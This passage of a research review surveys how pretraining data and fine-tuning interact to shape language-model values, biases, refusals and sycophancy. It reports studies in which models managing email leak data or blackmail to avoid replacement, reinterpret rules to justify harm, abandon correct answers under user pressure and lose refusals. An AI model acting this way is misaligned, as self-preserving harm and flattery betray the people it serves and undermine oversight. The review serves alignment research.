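For the hardest task, the misalignment rate in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% as the share in pretraining increased. The rate in the area used for the bad fine-tuning rose too, but this doesn't explain the whole increase, because the ratio of the rate in other areas to the rate in that area also rose, from 0.20 to 0.37. For the easiest task, the rate in other areas stayed between 15% and 18% regardless of the pretraining data.

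The effect of pretraining therefore persisted through a round of alignment training, at least on the hard task. This is consistent with the finding that toxic text makes toxicity easier to remove, since the same early data could make a behaviour easier both to suppress and to bring back. But even the lowest share of misaligned answers was far higher than one would expect in web text, and the artificial tasks can't show whether harmful conduct would spread in the same way.

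### The same fine-tuning, different values

Fine-tuning examples usually show what a model should do but don't establish why. A model spec, or constitution, is a document in which a developer describes how its model should behave. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, tried to teach a model the reasons first. They generated many documents discussing a spec and its reasons, and trained a model on them before fine-tuning it on example conversations.

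In their simplest example, the assistant in the fine-tuning conversations expresses preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is affordable, because it is American, or because of its taste. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by valuing affordable things, and another that explained them by a fondness for American things. They trained one copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then trained both on the same cheese conversations.

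The copy trained on the affordability documents generalised to preferring cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other generalised to more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The result held on average across four runs with different random seeds. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly.

The arithmetic from persona selection offers one way to understand this. Suppose that a character who values affordable things would express each cheese preference 90% of the time, that a character who values American things would do the same, and that a character with neither value would do so 50% of the time. With invented starting probabilities, five cheese examples have the following effect:

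| Documents before fine-tuning | Values affordability, before → after | Values American things, before → after | Neither, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% → 22% | 2% → 22% | 96% → 56% |
| Affordability | 30% → 84% | 2% → 6% | 68% → 10% |
| American things | 2% → 6% | 30% → 84% | 68% → 10% |

Both values predict the conversations equally well, so the conversations can't favour one over the other. They only make "neither" less likely, and the value that the documents had made more plausible gains the most probability. In this example, neither the documents nor the conversations are enough alone.

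This is an unusually clear interaction because the earlier documents changed what the model learned from fine-tuning, not just how well the fine-tuning worked. Both copies received the same kinds of training, so extra training alone can't explain the difference. However, the documents came after ordinary pretraining, so the result doesn't show that web text has the same effect.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In their tests, a model manages a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and has the chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The spec explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations without tools. The table gives the average rate of harmful actions for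 two 32-billion-parameter models. The middle column is for fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning.

| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with reasoning | Spec documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The documents made a large difference to Qwen2.5. For Qwen3, fine-tuning with reasoning had already achieved most of the reduction. When the researchers used much more of this fine-tuning, both rates approached zero and the documents no longer gave an advantage. A harder test might still show a difference between the two methods, but the documents may matter less when a developer has plenty of good fine-tuning data.

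The content of the spec mattered too. Models trained on a spec with five bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time. Adding detailed sub-rules reduced the rate to 12%, and adding the reasons for each rule reduced it to 2%.

### Anthropic's and Google's trials on their own models

Anthropic also found that including reasons in the training data helped when it tried to stop Claude from misbehaving as an agent. As part of the same work that used constitution documents and stories to reduce blackmail, Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which it resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these responses lowered it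 to about 1%.

Conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice worked just as well, though they looked much less like the test. Three million tokens of this advice had the same effect as 85 million tokens of conversations that imitated the test more closely, and the model trained on the advice also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the responses was crucial. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the rate rose to 19%.

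Kutasov and colleagues also compared documents about the constitution with chats containing the same information, and found that the documents were better at teaching a model what the constitution said. They think this is because models learn most of their facts from documents in pretraining and learn from chats how to use those facts. However, a model can know what the constitution says without adopting it. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

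The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but in the experiment with trading clerks, reinforcement learning removed most of the documents' effect. The rewards may explain the difference, because Anthropic's tasks rewarded harmlessness, which the constitution documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

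Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted both Anthropic methods for Gemini 3 Flash, a model much closer to commercial use than the Qwen models. The team wrote a document listing desirable traits. It generated articles, emails and forum threads about a Gemini with those traits, as well as chats in which the assistant displayed them. It then tested the models in situations unlike the training data. In one test, Gemini played a therapist whose client tried to get it to endorse delusions. In another, an automated auditor had five turns to provoke it into violating a trait.

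Fine-tuning on the chats improved results on all the alignment tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests, often adding to the benefit of the chats. This result for documents is weaker than the one for Qwen2.5. Google's chats had already been carefully critiqued and rewritten, which may have left less room for the documents to improve results, as with Qwen3 and large amounts of reasoning data.

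The Google team also found that its early models could list the intended values after training on the documents, but did not reliably act on them in conversation. In Anthropic's experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. These findings are compatible if recall is necessary for the method to work but not sufficient.

Tice and colleagues recommend adding documents partly because it needs no new algorithm and seemed to reduce their models' general ability only slightly. Google's team, by contrast, spent many weeks without a positive result, and its models often became much less capable. The team thinks starting from a pretrained model helped, because training a finished assistant on documents can make it lose the ability to chat or use tools. This loss can look like success on a safety test, because a model that can no longer use its email tool won't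 send blackmail.

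## Experiments that cross base models with fine-tuning data

Most of the experiments so far changed what a model trained on before fine-tuning and kept the fine-tuning the same, while other studies post-trained the same base model in different ways. To compare the influence of the two stages, researchers have to vary both. The simplest way is a two-by-two design, which fine-tunes two base models on each of two datasets separately, producing four models.

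### Dividing a behaviour between two stages

Suppose the four models misbehave at these invented rates:

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base A | 40% | 20% |
| Base B | 30% | 10% |

Switching to dataset 2 lowers the result by 20 percentage points with either base model, and switching to base B lowers it by 10 points with either dataset. Because neither effect depends on the other choice, the 30-point gap between the best and worst models divides into 20 points from the data and 10 from the base.

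Suppose instead that base B gives 30% and 28%. Dataset 2 then lowers the rate by 20 points on base A but only 2 on base B, so the effect of the data depends on the base. The gap between the 40% model and the 28% model can now be divided in two ways. Changing the base first and then the data lowers the rate by 10 points and then by 2. Changing the data first lowers it by 20 points, and switching to base B then raises it by 8. Neither order is more correct, so no share of the behaviour can be assigned to either stage alone.

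The contributions in the table are constant only when measured in percentage points. Their effect on the odds differs between the base models, since dataset 2 cuts base A's odds of misbehaving to 38% of their previous value and base B's to 26%. The second case is a reversal, so it counts as an interaction whether the effects are measured in percentage points or in odds.

### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

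Many people prefer a certain \$3,000 to an 80% chance of \$4,000, although the gamble is worth \$3,200 on average. Psychologists call this cognitive bias the certainty effect. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested language models for it by comparing their answers with those in a control choice where neither prize was certain. If a model takes the \$3,000 option 90% of the time when it is certain and 70% of the time when it is not, its bias score is 0.20. Mistral's base model scored 0.03 and its instruction-tuned version 0.29, and the GPT-3 and T5 families changed in the same direction. Fine-tuning therefore seems to create or strengthen the bias, but this comparison can't show whether the same data would do so in a different base model.

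Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) addressed this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, using OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo had previously been fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. The resulting models had opposite scores on some biases, including the certainty effect. In a procedure they call cross-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on each dataset separately, with three random seeds per combination, which made twelve models.

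They measured 32 biases. For 30 of them, the score is

$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)},$$

where $a_1$ is the model's answer to a neutral question, $a_2$ is its answer when the question includes something that might bias it, and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means a human-like bias. In one test of anchoring, a manager has to decide what share of some equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The second version first asks whether the share should be more than 74%. A model that answers 50% to the neutral version and 70% to the other scores 20/70, or about 0.29.

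The table shows average scores over the three seeds for four of the biases:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Illusion of control | 0.10 | 0.23 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Halo effect | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect, in which wording changes a decision, depends almost entirely on the base model, while negativity bias depends on the fine-tuning data. For the illusion of control, the effects of base and data are additive, since Flan gives a score 0.13 higher than Tulu-2 with either base. For the halo effect, in which one good trait colours the whole judgement, base and data interact, since using Flan instead of Tulu-2 lowers OLMo's score but raises T5's. These rows are only illustrations, because scores can vary widely between seeds. For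 example, the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.68, −0.03 and 0.10 on negativity bias.

### Whether models group by base or by data

To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as coordinates of a point and measured the distances between points. They then grouped the models by base or by fine-tuning data and calculated how well each grouping fitted. One of their measures, the silhouette score, is the average over all models of

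$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

where $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means two tight, distant groups, and a score near 0 means that the groups overlap.

They calculated it from the 32 bias scores and from about 6,000 scores for individual scenarios. As a further check, they used six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 or Mistral on either Tulu-2 or the ShareGPT conversations.

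| Grouping | OLMo and T5, 32 biases | OLMo and T5, scenarios | Llama 2 and Mistral, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| Same fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping the models by base model fit best every time. For OLMo and T5, it also beat at least 95% of random regroupings. The six outside models are too few for that test to be informative, because they can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways.

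Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. The comparison with fine-tuning data supports this, but all silhouette scores are close to zero. On the 32 biases, models with the same base were on average only 11% closer together than models with different bases. For models with the same fine-tuning data, the figure was 4%. Knowing a model's base therefore helps predict its biases but leaves much of the variation unexplained. The clustering also compares only the overall influence of each stage, so it can't detect an interaction like the one in the halo effect.

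In these experiments, "pretraining" covers several differences between base models. OLMo and T5 differ in training text, tokeniser, architecture and size, and any of these could explain the results. Llama 2 and Mistral are closer in size and design, but they still differ in more than their training text.

The training method may also have exaggerated the base model's influence. To save computation, Itzhak and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-64 correction has about 0.5 million entries to learn, instead of about 16.8 million. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their models recovered at least 85% of the original fine-tuning's gain on MMLU's exam questions, but not all of its effect on biases. On one measure of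 belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, the original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 and their versions averaged 0.10. For status quo bias, the figures were 0.86 and 0.19. The Llama 2 and Mistral results ease this concern, because those models had undergone full fine-tuning.

### Larger crossings and political stances

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence about LoRA from a much larger experiment. It crossed ten base models of roughly 7 billion parameters with ten datasets, using 1,000 examples from each, and compared the probabilities that the resulting models gave to text from a range of tests. The models grouped almost perfectly by base and only weakly by dataset, and LoRA gave results close to those of full fine-tuning. But small datasets limit how much any method can change a model,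 so the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning might matter more with the 350,000 examples that Itzhak and colleagues used.

The datasets had broadly similar effects on benchmark scores across the ten base models, with clear exceptions. Two datasets could have similar effects on one base model and conflicting effects on another. Datasets that a base model could already predict well tended to improve it more, which is one reason the same data can help one base model more than another.

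Benchmark scores and cognitive biases aren't values. Being swayed by an irrelevant number doesn't make a model dishonest or malicious, and developers rarely choose fine-tuning examples with anchoring in mind. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) came closer to values by asking models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty. They fully fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset. GPT-4o classified each answer's stance on the subject as supportive, opposed or neutral.

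The fine-tuning data strongly affected the models' answers on immigration. WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca barely changed that probability but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. The smaller Qwen model also became largely neutral with WildChat and more supportive with Alpaca. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, many of them refusals, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

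This is compatible with the results on cognitive biases. WildChat and Alpaca contain answers to questions much like those in the test, while instruction data seldom includes examples of responding to an anchor. Fine-tuning may determine the behaviours its examples demonstrate, while the base model has more influence over others. The two studies can't establish this because they also used different models, training methods and measures. Bhatia and colleagues did not try to separate the influence of pretraining, and their WildChat set had more than five times as many examples as their Alpaca set.

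### Bases that differ in only one respect

Experiments on subliminal learning can separate some of the differences grouped under "pretraining". In these experiments, researchers give a teacher model a preference, such as a favourite animal, and have it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers can pick up the preference, although the data never mentions animals. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested whether this requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model.

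The experiments used small Pythia models with 160 million parameters, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their pretraining text. A run counted as a success if the student gave the animal's name a higher probability than did any of the control students, which trained on numbers from a model without the preference.

| Teacher's and student's bases | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
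|---|---|---|
| Identical | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different in both | 19% | 0.8 points |

The success rates depend on the range of training settings that Tang and colleagues tried, but the contrast is large. Just shuffling the pretraining text greatly weakened the effect of the numbers, so inspecting a fine-tuning dataset can't always show what it will do to a particular base model. It is less clear which difference between base models matters most. In a set of OLMo models, transfer was somewhat stronger between models that shared only their pretraining corpus than between models that shared only their starting weights.

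### Changing the last pretraining data

Askin and colleagues considered pretraining large models from scratch on many different mixtures to require too much compute. Copying a partly trained model and changing only the data that comes next requires less. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (July 2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made six copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on 500 million more tokens from a different source: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, discussions of norms and AI governance, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts.

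All six copies then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusals. Afterwards they performed similarly on tests of refusal, knowledge and instruction-following. The web-text copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text copy 88.2%. Lu and colleagues then applied the same further training to both, using either DPO on general preferences or reinforcement learning on arithmetic. None of this training aimed to change refusals, but all of it reduced them:

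| Further training | Refusals lost, web text last | Refusals lost, safety text last |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |
| Reinforcement learning, greatest common divisors | 16.9 points | 6.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning, reaching a target number | 18.2 points | 10.5 points |

The safety-text copy started slightly lower and finished higher, so this interaction does not depend on the measurement scale. It also can't come from a difference in tokeniser, architecture or size. Both copies learned the arithmetic equally well, and in one run DPO changed their weights by almost the same amount, so the safety-text copy was not simply harder to train. Tests after SFT would not have revealed the difference, much as the *Safety Pretraining* models looked alike until they were fine-tuned on maths.

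The text's content and its position in training both affected how much protection it gave. The discussions of norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent protection, so copying refusal phrases probably doesn't explain the safety text's effect. The educational text gave partial protection. In another test, two copies of the model trained on the same safety text and the same web text in opposite orders. After SFT and DPO, the refusal rate fell by about 21 points in the copy trained on the safety text last and by about 36 points in the other.

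The effect also appeared in a Pythia model, but it shrank as the 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining. In OLMo 2, the safety text's advantage under DPO was 9.1 points when the added text was about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1% (with wide variation between seeds), and about 0.5 points at 0.01%. Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of midtraining were nearly 2% of its main pretraining run, so the data seen last could plausibly matter in a full-sized model too. However, Lu and colleagues tested only models with about a billion parameters.

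More refusals did not make the model clearly safer. The safety-text copy of OLMo 2 also refused more questions that sounded sensitive but were harmless, and a classifier for harmful content found at most a weak difference between the two copies' responses.

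## Behaviour measured at checkpoints through training

Crossed experiments compare models after training has finished, but researchers can also test checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved during training, to see when a behaviour appears. In an invented example, a model flatters users in 10% of conversations at the end of pretraining, 40% after SFT and 42% after DPO. Most of the increase happened during SFT, but this doesn't show what caused it. The SFT data may have taught flattery on its own, or only because of something the base model had already learned. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, point out that each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so a single training sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from the influence of earlier stages.

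Conclusions about a training stage also depend on which checkpoints are compared. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how often SmolLM3 dropped a correct answer when a user disputed it. The rate was 65.9% for the base model, 24.5% after a further phase of midtraining and 53.4% after SFT. The rate more than doubled during SFT, but comparing only the base and SFT models would suggest that SFT had lowered it.

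### A planted verdict and a neutral control

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with a user's opinion or objection when the user has given no new evidence. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) tracks it across 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints come from 30 lineages, each of which runs from early pretraining to a released model.

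Early and late checkpoints may give different first answers to a question, which makes their reactions to the user's reply hard to compare, so Huang and Cai write the first answer themselves. In one of their 240 moral stories, the narrator bakes cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and uses peanuts instead of chocolate chips. The user asks whether this was wrong or acceptable, and the researchers insert "wrong" as the assistant's verdict. The user then replies in one of several ways. In an opposing opinion, the user is fairly confident that the act was acceptable. In a bare challenge, the user asks something like "Are you sure?" without naming another verdict. In a neutral remark, the user mentions only that they have been looking at the question again this evening. The model then gives a second verdict, and the researchers record the probabilities of "wrong" and "acceptable".

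The neutral remark is needed because models also abandon planted verdicts under no pressure at all. At the end of its main pretraining phase, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 did so 46% of the time. Huang and Cai subtract this effect to measure capitulation:

$$S_{\text{op}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{r}\big[\text{flip}(r, \text{opposing}) - \text{flip}(r, \text{neutral})\big],$$

where $r$ is the planted verdict, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and flip is the probability that the second verdict differs from it. On the cookie story, the opposing opinion raised this probability from 12% to 94% for Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% for Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. Both models come from the same 8-billion-parameter base.

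Huang and Cai also measure deference, which is how far the second verdict follows the user's stated opinion, regardless of which verdict the researchers planted. Neither measure depends on which verdict is right, so a model also counts as yielding if a user talks it out of approving of the peanuts.

### How much a model yields

The amount of yielding is the average of $S_{\text{op}}$ over all the stories. In most lineages, models already yielded before post-training. In Olmo 3 7B, the amount rose from 0.24 at the end of the main pretraining phase to 0.59 2,000 steps into midtraining, when instruction data entered the mixture.

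$S_{\text{op}}$ rose partly because the model changed its verdict more often after an opposing opinion, from about 70% of the time to 91%. It also kept its verdict more often after the neutral remark, which accounts for roughly two fifths of the rise. Capitulation to bare challenges increased only in the next 2,000 steps, from −0.03 to 0.17. Deference to an opinion included in the original question, before the model had given any answer, stayed at about 0.33. Olmo 3 could therefore already follow an opinion in a prompt, but its behaviour in a conversation changed at the start of midtraining.

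Instruction data is a plausible cause because much of it consists of such exchanges, but other lineages complicate this explanation. K2-Horizon 3.7B already yielded at the first checkpoint its developers released, and how much it yielded showed no lasting trend over the next 52 checkpoints. The pretraining text for Apertus 8B included instruction-style material, yet its score stayed between 0.08 and 0.26 throughout pretraining. SFT then raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. Huang and Cai note that data, objective, model size and length of training all change together, so they can locate a change "without isolating a causal ingredient".

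Post-training made some models yield more and others less. Across 29 lineages, the median change between the base and released model was 0.11. From the same Olmo 3 7B base, post-training produced an Instruct version that yielded less and a Think version that yielded more.

### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can give in to pressure equally often on average but on different questions. Suppose pressure raises one model's chance of changing its verdict by 80 percentage points on questions about stories A and B and not at all on C and D, while another model shows the reverse. Both average 40 points, but testing the second model only on A and B, where the first gives in, would miss the effect of pressure on it.

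To compare such patterns, Huang and Cai calculate the effect of pressure on each story in log-odds. On this scale, a change from 50% to 73% is about the same size as one from 90% to 96%, so a story doesn't look resistant just because the model was already likely to change its verdict. The list of effects for all 240 stories is the model's item map.

They then test how well an earlier checkpoint predicts the released model's map. Some verdicts are easy to dislodge even without pressure, and this alone could make two maps look alike. The researchers therefore start with a prediction based on 16 numbers per story that describe the earlier checkpoint's verdicts without pressure, which they call its unpressured profile. They add the checkpoint's own item map to the prediction and calculate

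$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{SSE}(\text{profile} + \text{map})}{\text{SSE}(\text{profile})},$$

where SSE is the sum of squared errors on stories left out of the fitting. If the error is 100 using the profile alone and 15 using both, $I$ is 0.85, because the map has removed 85% of the remaining error.

The table gives $I$ for predictions of six released models. A sibling is a model trained from the same base with different post-training. For Tülu 3 8B, the best sibling was Meta's Instruct model.

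| Released model | Base | Its own SFT checkpoint | Its own DPO checkpoint | Best sibling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Tülu 3 70B | −0.01 | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.11 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.21 |

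The DPO checkpoint has an advantage, since only reinforcement learning separates it from the released model. But closeness in training isn't enough by itself for one checkpoint to predict another. During pretraining, neighbouring checkpoints of Olmo, Apertus and SmolLM3 predicted little of each other's maps, with median $I$ between 0.01 and 0.13. The jump from base to SFT and the weak predictions from siblings are better evidence that post-training forms the pattern. K2-Horizon 3.7B also supports this, since its pattern was fairly stable during midtraining, with a median of 0.60 between neighbours, but still predicted little of the released model's pattern.

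Pretraining can contribute to the pattern even when the base model scores low, because $I$ leaves out whatever the unpressured profile already explains. In some lineages, the profile of a pretraining checkpoint explained 30% to 45% of the variation in the released model's map. The base may also affect what a given post-training route does. Testing that would require applying the same route to several bases, as in cross-tuning.

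The results were similar for 240 true or false factual claims. When Huang and Cai combined the effects of all 13 kinds of pressure, Tülu 3 8B's own DPO checkpoint removed 76% of the remaining error, while the best sibling removed 2%. However, both sets of questions are in English and allow only two answers. The error bars cover variation between questions, not between repeated training runs.

The five Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, were an exception. The base's combined map removed 94% of the remaining error for the version trained on mathematics, 91% for code and 33% for instruction-following. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics apparently leaves the pattern mostly intact, whereas SFT on conversations replaces it. These figures come from conversations with plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. The exception looks weaker with the chat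 template that developers use for the released model, where the range for the five models fell from 33–94% to 5–76%.

Auditors who can check only some questions can use this pattern to choose them. Huang and Cai listed the fifth of stories on which pressure most affected Tülu 3 70B's written replies. A list of the same length from the model's own DPO checkpoint was 90% correct, compared with 50% for a list from a sibling model and the 20% expected by chance.

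### Why studies of sycophancy disagree

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on preference training, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. Yang and colleagues tested this on SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 with three benchmarks covering disputed facts, matters of opinion and personal advice. In all nine comparisons, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

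The 92% figure somewhat overstates the case, because a model that ignored the user's views would score about 50% on the opinion benchmark. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO. The first score is 92% of the second, but 83% if both are measured from 50%. Later training can also matter, since Olmo 3's largest increase on this benchmark, 11.7 points, came during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, after DPO.

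Preference training could also affect a model indirectly, through its SFT data. Other models, which had been through preference training, wrote much of the SFT data for these three models. A new model could pick up a habit of agreeing from those examples, and its checkpoints would then show the habit starting during SFT.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that the stage at which sycophancy appears depends on the kind of sycophancy. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages on multiple-choice questions. A claim in the prompt influenced every base model, and a professor's claim had more influence than a claim from a stranger who was usually wrong. In conversation, the base models mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected without suggesting another answer. Every post-trained checkpoint abandoned correct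 answers more often than its base model did. Tülu 3 did so most often after SFT and less often after DPO.

They also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. Let a model's gap be the difference in log-probability between its own answer and the one the user suggests, and let

$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{before}} - \text{gap}_{\text{after}}.$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a base model has a gap of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 1.5, so it switches. After post-training, its gap is 6 and the same suggestion pushes it by 3. The suggestion now has twice the influence, but the model keeps its answer and looks less sycophantic. In the real models, post-training increased the typical lead of the preferred answer over the runner-up by a factor of two to twenty.

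The results for conversations seem to conflict with Huang and Cai's finding that most base models already give in to the user, probably in part because the tests differ. Yao and colleagues challenged each model on a correct answer it had given itself, which it may be less likely to abandon than one the researchers planted. Their objection also named no other answer, which is weaker pressure than a stated opinion, as it was for Olmo 3 in midtraining. When the user did name a different answer, even their Llama 3.1 base model switched about half the time. Four of their five model lineages also appear in Huang and Cai's study, so a difference in models probably doesn't explain the whole conflict.

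### Value drifts during post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues tracked a model's opinions using 50 questions on each of 11 topics. The model answered every question five times at each checkpoint. GPT-4o rated the answers, and the ratings were averaged over each topic to give the probability of a supportive, neutral or opposed stance. Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability over a training stage, and drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest point.

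In the crossed experiments, SFT on WildChat made the smaller Llama 3 model more neutral on immigration, with a drift time of only 0.09. That neutrality came mainly from refusals, which made up 62% of a sample of 500 neutral WildChat examples. The other 38% discussed the subject in a balanced way.

The researchers then applied preference optimisation with two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They compared DPO with PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF, and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and requires the preferred response to score higher than the rejected one by a set margin. Stances mostly stayed close to where they were after SFT. On immigration, for example, DPO with UltraFeedback changed no stance by more than 12 points. Exceptions included a 27-point rise in support for climate action with SimPO.

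A likely reason is that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ more in tone or length. If both responses support immigration, making supportive answers more likely raises both terms in the DPO loss and hardly changes the difference between them. Changing the stance therefore does little to reduce the loss.

To test this, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supportive and an opposed response to each of 9,453 prompts. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supportive response was always preferred and one in which the opposed response was. The table shows by how many percentage points this training changed the probability of the preferred stance in the smaller Llama 3 model after SFT on WildChat.

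| Topic | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |
| Abortion | Support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Death penalty | Support | 0 | +30 | −1 |
| Death penalty | Oppose | +14 | +81 | −1 |

Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's stances substantially when the data contrasts them. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the methods' different effects to their objectives. For example, PPO penalises departures from the SFT model, and SimPO's objective produces little further change once the model reaches the target margin. But they ran DPO at a learning rate twenty times higher than PPO and SimPO, which could explain part of its larger effect. They also argue that DPO moves a model only partway towards a stance that SFT has made unlikely. That fits the immigration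 results better than the abortion results, where opposition rose by 90 points from a low starting level.

Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether the effects of SFT last. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers, varying the share that matched the majority view of Democrats from 0% to 100%. The resulting copies ranged from always siding with Republicans to almost always siding with Democrats. A second round of SFT on a roughly even mixture brought every copy back to the middle. DPO on an even mixture instead left them close to where the first round had put them, and the most partisan copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach balance. Because the researchers set the mixtures, this is evidence that the data caused the changes. The result of the same DPO also depended on the earlier SFT, so the two stages of post-training interacted.

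### Why the findings on values and sycophancy are compatible

Huang and Cai trace the tendency to yield to the user back to pretraining in most lineages, while Bhatia and colleagues conclude that SFT largely sets a model's values. The two findings concern different behaviours and different parts of training. A model could learn from web text to go along with the person it is talking to, and later learn from WildChat to avoid taking sides on immigration.

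*Value Drifts* also starts from finished base models and deliberately excludes pretraining. It can show that SFT moved a model far from its starting point, but not how much that starting point contributed to the result. That contribution could last, since *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, 2026) found that reward models trained on identical preference data still differed in their values depending on whether they came from Llama or Gemma. The finding that SFT matters more than later stages also doesn't show that it matters more than pretraining. Google DeepMind, for example, credited pretraining and SFT together in its work on Gemini.

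The results for DPO seem to conflict, but they come from different measures. In Tülu 3 8B, the share of remaining error that the model's own checkpoint removed rose from 44% after SFT to 85% after DPO, so the pattern of yielding changed a lot during DPO. In *Value Drifts*, DPO on standard data changed little, but the paper reports averages over the 50 questions on a topic, which correspond to Huang and Cai's measure of amount, not pattern. If DPO made a model 20 points more supportive on 25 immigration questions and 20 points less supportive on the other 25, its average stance would not change. Comparing the stances question by question before and after DPO would show whether this happened.

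## Internal representations before and after alignment

Tests on checkpoints show when a behaviour appears, but the mechanism that produces it may have formed earlier. If a base model already represents cruelty or flattery, post-training may only need to change how strongly those representations affect its answers. Researchers have therefore looked for such representations in base models and compared them with those in the post-trained versions.

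### Finding and using a direction

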